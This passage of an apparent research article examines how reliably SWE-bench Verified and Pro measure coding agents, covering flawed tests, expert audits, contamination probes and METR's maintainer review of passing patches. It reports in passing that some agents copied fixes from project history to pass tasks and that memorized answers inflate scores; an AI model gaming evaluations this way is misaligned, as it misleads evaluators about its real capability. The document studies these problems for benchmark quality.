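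Some tests may still be too strict. Even after correction, 45 of the 53 tasks (85%) had at least one newly rejected patch, compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%), though perhaps those tasks are harder to get exactly right. Leaving out all 53 reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average fall in resolve rate from 14.56 to 11.22 points. Allowing for overly strict tests could therefore lower the estimate considerably, but most of the remaining tests would have to be too strict to account for the whole result.

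Li and colleagues screened their tests more strictly. They rewrote each human fix in ways that don't change its behavior, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discarded any test that a rewritten version failed. This screening removes tests that depend on how the code is written, but it can't catch a test like the one for 42 characters, because every rewritten version would still cut the output at the same length. To catch those, they used a language model to judge whether a test was specific to the human fix.

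Older research on program repair suggests that many disagreements of this kind are real errors. Wu and colleagues describe a study that ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct. Sixteen failed, and closer inspection showed that 10 of these patches were wrong and the other 6 failures were false alarms. The study covered Java bugs and much simpler tools, so the proportion may not hold for coding agents. Of the 26 differing patches that Wang and colleagues could judge, 22 were wrong, but they could not judge twice as many because the issue did not make the correct behavior clear.

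### Changes in leaderboard order

Weak tests can distort comparisons between agents as well as inflate scores, because some agents lose more points than others when the tests are corrected. UTBoost's corrections, which combined new tests with the better parser, changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon Q Developer had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. The corrections disqualified seven of its patches and three of devlo's, which left them tied at 53.6%.

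All 30 agents changed rank under SWE-ABS's tests. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first with 65.4%, and an agent from the company Sonar rose from eighth to second.

The reshuffling is less dramatic than it looks, because only 8.4 points had separated the first agent from the thirtieth. The original scores of the 29 models with the minimal scaffold were spread more widely, from 8.0% to 74.4%. Seventeen of those models kept their position, and none moved more than three places.

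## Expert audits of the benchmark's tasks

Re-testing patches that passed cannot reveal false rejects, so someone has to review the tasks that agents fail and decide whether the agent or the test was wrong. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 and for its successor, SWE-bench Pro, a few months later.

### Tests that reject correct patches

The best reported score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its o3 model attempted each task 64 times and did not consistently solve 138 of the tasks. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

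The engineers found serious problems in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of the human fix that the issue does not mention. In 26, they were too wide, checking behavior that is not part of the issue's request. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes a program for drawing class diagrams. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers write into their code, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` would appear as `a : String`. The human fix put part of the work into a new function, and the test file begins by importing it:

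`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue does not mention the name `get_annotation`. If a patch has no function of that name in that file, Python stops with an import error before running any tests, so a patch that draws the right diagram scores the same as an empty one. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, and three developers reviewed this one for Verified, but neither check removed it.

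The wide example concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds the numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder on division by *p*. According to the issue, the function missed the root 0 in cases such as `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The human pull request fixed this fault and two others, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The agent receives only the issue about the missing root, but the tests cover all three faults. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing root and then failed the tests for the other two faults.

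False rejects like these should be rarer in ordinary development. Someone who fixes a bug usually writes the test too, so the names match, and an agent that breaks an existing test can read the error and respond. The false rejects occur because the benchmark grades one patch with tests written for another. The 59.4% figure is therefore useful for interpreting benchmark scores but is little guide to how often a project's own test suite rejects good work.

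### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The audit covered the tasks that o3 found hard, and an unfair test makes a task look hard. If the other 362 tasks are sound, the 82 flawed ones make up about 16% of the benchmark. That assumption is reasonable for false rejects, since o3 passed those 362 tasks reliably. However, its passes don't show whether the tests are too weak, because weak tests are easy to pass.

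Brand and Denain had estimated a lower share of invalid tasks in June 2025, between 5% and 10%. They started from 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, inspected 40 and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved gave 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper bound. In one task they called invalid, the issue mentioned a fault with negative hours, but the tests also covered negative minutes.

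OpenAI's engineers nevertheless found flaws in a larger share of the tasks they reviewed. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be flawed, just under 10% of the benchmark, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from this difference in rates. Six engineers per task have more chances to notice a hidden requirement than two researchers do. They may also disagree more about what a competent programmer could infer.

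Claude Opus 5 has since resolved 97.0% of the tasks, leaving only 15 unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible". If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 84%. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Models may pass such tasks because a strong model can sometimes guess the name a maintainer would choose, because some of the engineers' verdicts were too harsh, or because the model has memorized the answer.

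### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Verified is at high risk of it. Brand and Denain point out that half its issues date from 2020 or earlier, and that public datasets of GitHub issues and pull requests are available for training.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, human fix and tests, and it could spend 15 turns trying to elicit details, adjusting its approach as it went. It could also supply the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added to what GPT-5 had given. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI published one strong example for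 each model, and the three examples show different things.

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of the Django task about usernames ending in a line break. It reproduced the human fix in both places, with the file name and line numbers.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of an issue's title, about a database query that Django made when no username was given. It named the right method and wrote the condition that the human fix adds, `if username is None or password is None`. But it put the check before the lines that look for the username under another field name, whereas the human fix puts it after them. Its version would have turned away some valid logins.
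- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy that the human fix deletes. It clearly knew the file. Those lines belong to the old code, though, which any agent working on the task can read.

OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced strong examples. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. A model that can recite a fix when prompted for it may not use that fix when working from an issue.

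A task about Django's form-handling code offers more direct evidence. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

Memory probably matters most on tasks like this. When the issue is clear and the tests are fair, a capable agent can work out the fix, and remembering it only saves time. In the Pylint task, the issue contains no hint of the name `get_annotation`, so an agent that remembers the name passes while an equally skilled one has to guess. As models solve nearly all the fair tasks, the differences between their scores depend increasingly on the unfair ones, and therefore on what each model has memorized.

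There is little evidence on the overall size of contamination's effect. Brand and Denain report that on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, a model did better on issues from after its training cutoff than on earlier ones, the opposite of what contamination would be expected to cause. However, the sample was small and the later issues may have been easier. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older benchmarks of short functions, which found a large gap, 32–62.5%, between performance on the problems most similar to the training data and on those least similar.

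A model can also become too specialized without seeing any answers. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines models trained on logs of SWE-bench runs. Models often ranked differently on a separate set of Django tasks than on SWE-bench.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had designed it to reduce both unfair tests and contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that companies would keep such code out of their training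 data for legal reasons. Another 858 tasks, also from copyleft projects, remain secret, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

The tasks are larger than those in Verified. The average human fix changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines.

To prevent false rejects, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests. They also named any new functions or classes that the tests call. One task is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalog. Its eight requirements name a function that the agent must write and state that `STAGED_SOURCES` must include `"google_books"`. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, with instructions this detailed, the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a specification more than whether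 it can make sense of a vague report.

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to false rejects, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some requirements describe behavior that an agent would otherwise have to guess. In the Open Library task, for example, the server should use Google Books only if two options in the request are both on. A patch that ignores this rule doesn't do what the developers intended, even if nobody told the agent about the rule.

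Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the private code, about five points lower than on the public tasks. Less memorization or harder code could explain the drop.

OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure makes the rise look steeper than it was, because it is GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per attempt. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits, but 41.8% in the paper's main results.

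### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter processed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two groups of reviewers then examined only the flagged tasks.

In the first review, agents built on OpenAI's Codex ran the tests and studied the surrounding code. This helped them tell which details a programmer could infer from a project's conventions and which nobody could infer. After several such passes, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken. In the second review, five software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and human fix before reading the automated analysis, and judged 249 tasks broken.

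The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another Open Library task broken by a small mismatch. The instructions call for a single space, but the hidden test requires two.

| Audit | Task set | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | Verified (500) | 40 | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
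| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified (500) | 138 | 82 | 16% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents and a researcher | Pro (731) | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | Pro (731) | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |

The last three rows count every task that the reviewers did not examine as sound, so the true shares could be higher.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into overly strict tests, underspecified instructions, misleading instructions and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches pass. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agent pipeline chose for 4.1% (about 30).

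One possible reason is that an agent can investigate the failed attempts caused by an overly strict test, whereas a missing test causes no failures. But the engineers were also more likely to call a task broken in general, and nobody has established which group was right where they disagreed.

The way auditors choose tasks affects what they find. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Its author used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks, rather than tasks that had looked suspicious, and the most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, people with an invitation should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks this requirement.

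The same post describes a test that requires a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, had an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly worked like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. An agent that implements the operator correctly therefore fails. Flipt's developers merged the mistake, which neither their tests nor any human review they did had caught, and corrected it later.

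In May 2026, Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated the error rates of both benchmarks' tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), it ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and had a language model judge the patches. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

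In the terms of the theory section, *s* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.085. If 60 of 100 patches are correct, the tests accept about 46 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The agent scores 49% instead of 60%, but 93% of the patches that pass are correct. On these figures, SWE-bench Pro understates what an agent can do, and a pass is fairly good evidence that a patch is correct. The figures depend on one model's judgment, and Datacurve had an interest in the result.

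The problems that OpenAI's engineers found in 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks make high scores harder to interpret. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so even if it passes all 482 of the others, it must also pass at least 105 of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests could account for about 69 of these passes. Likely explanations for the rest include good guesses, memory and the copying of fixes from project history described earlier.

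OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. It did not name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. In its view, issues and pull requests make poor benchmark tasks because people wrote them to collaborate, often over a long exchange, and the description, code and tests do not always match.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) supports this explanation. Ding built a program that looks for names, file paths and exact wordings that a test needs but the instructions omit. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 tasks had a test that relied on a name or path an agent could not have inferred. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Across four other benchmarks, the flaw affected a third or more of the tasks when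 the instructions came from release notes or a model's summary, and almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish:

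- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- which unstated names and other details the tests require
- what they did to prevent and detect leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a score with the broken tasks removed. When OpenAI created Verified in 2024, it did release its reviewers' annotations for all the tasks they had examined. Ding's study comes closer, with a public audit tool, lists of affected tests and the details missing from the instructions.

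A second score may make less difference than Ganhotra's argument suggests. When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, the agents' ranking stayed the same, although scores shifted within individual projects and the flawed tests had favored agents that reproduced the original names. Someone choosing between two agents might make the same choice with either score. The correction matters more to a manager who reads 70% as the share of bugs an agent can handle.

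Labor is another obstacle. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task for one audit and five for the other. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, propose having agents inspect each task, arguing that human annotators cannot reliably catch hidden assumptions and brittle grading. OpenAI also found agents useful for this work, but its engineers reported more than twice as many low-coverage tests as its agents did. That is a reason to keep people involved in audits meant to find wrong patches that pass.

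The benchmark's makers have said little in public about the criticism. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited all of SWE-bench Pro and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported raising the problem on the project's page and getting no reply. Deng and colleagues had already noted in their original paper that a correct solution may fail the tests, and suggested that future versions also assess readability, security and design. On its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale AI advises engineering managers to keep human oversight and review a critical part of their work, and to judge an agent by its performance on their own code.

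### What developers report now

AI companies moved away from the old benchmarks gradually. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI included a SWE-bench Pro score in its April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5, with a warning about evidence of memorization. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch that its memorization checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. In August, a month after OpenAI's second audit, the technical report for *Intern-S2-Preview* still gave results for Pro and Multilingual. Its developers had altered the Pro test environment to stop agents from finding the answers in the project history.

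Current scores on Pro depend heavily on who runs the test. *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that the best result on Scale AI's own public leaderboard in September 2026 was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. It also lists scores that developers reported themselves, including 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two results come from different models with different scaffolds, so the gap does not show how much developers exaggerate, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge how hard the benchmark still is.

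Some companies now report results on tests that outsiders cannot inspect. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic and Cursor have also published scores on internal benchmarks. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the flaws in SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra wants the audit-trail rule to cover these benchmarks too.

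Other evaluators have moved to newly written tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the project history. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points as a result, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages, typically one per repository. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk, Datacurve commissioned the tasks instead of collecting old pull requests, so an agent has no published solution to remember or look up.

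New tasks can address contamination and unfair tests, but they still need a standard for what counts as a good patch. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) continues a series in which open-source maintainers wrote the criteria for whether a patch was fit to merge. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, while other patches earn partial credit for correctness, design and thoroughness. When the benchmark came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition sells its own coding agent, but its SWE-2 model scored only 23.9%, down from 50.0% on the previous version.

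## Blind review of passing patches by project maintainers

METR has twice taken patches written by agents and asked reviewers whether a project could merge them. Its own staff did the reviewing in 2025, and maintainers of the projects did it in 2026. Both studies followed a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. That result was surprising, because the best models could already resolve about half of SWE-bench Verified. One possible explanation was that patches that pass the tests still need a lot of work. (A follow-up trial did not settle whether the slowdown persists. METR (2026) judged its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.)

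### The first review, by METR's staff

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the slowdown trial. Fifteen came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

METR's staff then picked one run per task at random, reviewed 15 of the patches, and judged none ready to merge. The table gives counts of the problems they found.

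| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few new tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

Apart from the first row, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. One stdlib task was to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's function passed all the tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, did not use an existing stdlib function for counting visible characters, and checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes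 to fix these problems. The average estimate for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate how often passing patches are acceptable. If 40% of passing patches were acceptable, all four would still fail review about 13% of the time. The reviewers were also not the people who decide what these projects merge.

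### How the maintainers reviewed patches

METR addressed both weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

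The patches came from earlier Epoch AI runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 reference patches, for a randomly chosen half of the issues.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state before the fix. It did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They knew that people had written some of them, but not that those were the fixes the project had merged. They saw the patches in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave. METR later found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw the same issue again.

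For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had no continuous integration, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents had not been properly prompted to write any. Ignoring missing tests made this review more lenient than METR's earlier one, in which every passing patch had too few tests.

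### The correction for reviewer noise

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although their own projects had merged every one. A raw acceptance rate would therefore make the agents look worse than they are, since even a patch good enough to merge has about a one-in-three chance of rejection in this setting. METR corrects for this by dividing each acceptance rate by the rate for reference patches:

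`corrected rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68`

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected acceptance rate is 50%. The correction does not change the benchmark scores, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

Most of the rejected reference patches were close to being accepted. Maintainers rated the average reference patch as 90% of the way to a merge, and about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way. METR takes this as a sign that the last step toward acceptance is partly subjective. Standards may also have risen since the projects merged the patches. METR cannot separate these explanations because it divided the scikit-learn patches between the project's two maintainers instead of asking both about the same ones.

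Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept a share *e* of bad patches by mistake, and *a* is the raw acceptance rate, the share of good patches is instead:

`(a - e) / (0.68 - e)`

With a raw rate of 40%, METR's method gives a corrected rate of 59%. If maintainers also accepted 10% of the bad patches, the corrected rate would be 52%. METR's correction therefore somewhat overstates the agents' performance, unless its baseline is wrong for other reasons.

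The baseline is also imprecise. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

The agents' benchmark scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates after the correction, down from 34.9 points before it. Both averages count every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject.

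The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR says that about half of the passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for noise. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) says that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the uncorrected figures.

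The gap is too large for the imprecise baseline to explain. If the true acceptance rate for reference patches were 54%, the corrected gap would be about 16 points, and at 80% it would be about 29. Even when METR loosened the standard to count every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to a merge, the agents' scores were still roughly half their automated test scores.

The corrected gap was in the same direction in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect a strict reviewer, strict project standards or worse patches.

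### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The tests wrongly accepted the patches in the first two groups, but a patch rejected for poor code may still work correctly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted more of its patches, but they also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

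METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing patches in the main analysis | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
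| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The exact minutes are not very reliable, because most of the benchmark's tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. The maintainers' column also uses raw decisions, without the correction for noise.

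The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. In the re-testing studies described earlier, between 1% and 20% of passing patches on Verified were judged wrong, depending on the tests, while the maintainers rejected about 60%, or about 40% after the correction. The agents and issues differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that functional errors don't explain all the rejections.

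Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and suggested that rejections may point to missing tests. He attributed the complaints about code quality largely to the maintainers' own opinions. That explanation is partly undercut by the reference patches, which the same maintainers approved much more often. Maintainers' preferences can explain the difference only if human patches suit them better. This is quite possible, because the people who wrote those patches knew the projects, and earlier maintainers had already asked for changes. But contributors also have to satisfy a project's preferences.

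### Whether the gap is growing

With the correction, benchmark scores rose by about 28 points a year and acceptance rates by about 18, a difference of 9.6 points. Without it, the difference was 15.5 points a year.

METR treats this as weak evidence. The corrected difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis leaves out GPT-5 and keeps only models that led the field at their release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score.

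Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that acceptance rates had not improved since early 2025. The post compares possible trends by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each trend to the other four, and predicting the missing acceptance rate. A flat line had the lowest squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for METR's rising line. The post concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year."

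The data can't support that. The typical errors, found by taking square roots, are 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the three curves predict almost equally badly. With five models, a simple curve often has the smallest error even if there is a real trend, because a sloping line has to extrapolate when the first or last model is left out. The analysis does show that METR's acceptance rates alone don't prove steady progress.

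Readers replying to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on LessWrong objected to the choice of models. The series mixes Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models with a larger Opus model and one from OpenAI, which could hide a trend within any one model line. It also stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where many users noticed a jump in quality. The post's author had acknowledged these claims but pointed out that nobody had measured acceptance rates for those models as carefully.

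Joel Becker, one of the four METR researchers on the study, expects the gap to matter less over time. According to The Decoder, he argued that even a tenfold shortfall disappears quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about six times longer when measured by the tests than by maintainers' decisions, a difference of between two and three doublings. At Becker's pace, models would satisfy maintainers on 50-minute tasks between mid-2026 and early 2027, about 8 to 16 months after Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025. This assumes that the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions doubles as fast as AI capabilities in general, which METR's data are too noisy to test.

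### Limits of the study

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while the reference patches had already been reviewed and revised, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and a reviewer's comment such as "use the existing function" might be enough to fix others. The study measures how often an agent's first draft is acceptable, not how often agents' pull requests succeed in live projects. One LessWrong reader guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests on the first pass too. METR's 68% can't confirm or refute that guess because it is based on final versions.

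The lack of continuous integration probably counted against the agents. In normal work, automated checks would catch formatting errors before a maintainer saw the patch, and an agent could correct them. Overlooking missing tests, however, counted in the agents' favor.

The blinding was also imperfect. Maintainers may have recognized some of the human fixes, which are part of their projects' history, and AI-written code often has a recognizable style. If they approved human fixes because they recognized them, the true baseline is below 68% and the agents' scores should be adjusted upward by more. Bias against code that looked AI-written would also have exaggerated the gap. METR did not ask the maintainers to guess where each patch came from, so the size of either effect is unknown.

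The issues are old and mostly small. Their reference patches change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's first review. The study covers one scaffold, a quarter of the benchmark's projects and no model newer than September 2025. METR adds that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

### Why METR and OpenAI disagree about false rejects

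METR's averages assume that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed, mostly tests that reject correct patches.

Much of the difference comes from how each group chose its tasks. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 had repeatedly failed, where unfair tests are more common. OpenAI's findings imply that about 16% of the whole benchmark has unfair tests, and Epoch AI had estimated 5–10%. METR found one such issue in 27, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 19%, so its result is consistent with both estimates.

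Sampling can't explain everything, though. METR's patches had also all failed the tests, so unfair tests should have been more common among those 27 issues than in the benchmark as a whole. The issues also came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample.

The two groups also judged different things, with OpenAI's engineers checking whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution and METR's maintainers checking whether a particular patch was fit to merge. An unfair test doesn't always lead to a false reject, because the agent's patch may be wrong anyway, or it may work but be too untidy to accept. Suppose that a third of the 27 issues (nine) had unfair tests, that half of the patches for them worked, and that maintainers accepted 40% of the working patches, as they did with patches that passed the tests. They would then find false rejects on about two issues (7%), which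 is close to the one they found.

A low rate of false rejects by METR's standard is therefore compatible with a high rate of unfair tests by OpenAI's. The false-reject rate affects the size of METR's gap. At 3.7%, the failing attempts would add less than two points to the average acceptance rate before the correction for noise. At 19%, they would add about eight points before the correction and 12 after it, halving the corrected gap of 24.2 points. The comparison between passing patches and human ones, at roughly 40% and 68%, does not depend on the false-reject rate.

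### Maintainers' standards and the models of 2026

No one appears to have repeated the blind review with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is the first version of the FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark and refers to METR's results. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain. Tests and other automated checks grade patches on some of the developers' merge criteria, and a language model grades them on the rest.

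In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, so at least 51.8% of its attempts on the full set must have met every essential criterion. These scores are not comparable with METR's because the tasks are different and no maintainer read the individual patches, so there is no equivalent of the 68% baseline.

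One of the tasks shows how a patch can work and still fail a maintainer's standard. The agent had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ program and use it for every warning. The function adds a prefix and sends the text to the standard error stream. For warnings of several lines, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

`LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n" << "second line\n";`

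Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream:

`LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"; std::cerr << "second line\n";`

Both versions print the same text, so a test that compares the output would accept either. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version would split each long warning between two places. The maintainer made this an essential criterion. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch and fixed the line later. METR's baseline suggests that maintainers often differ on such points.

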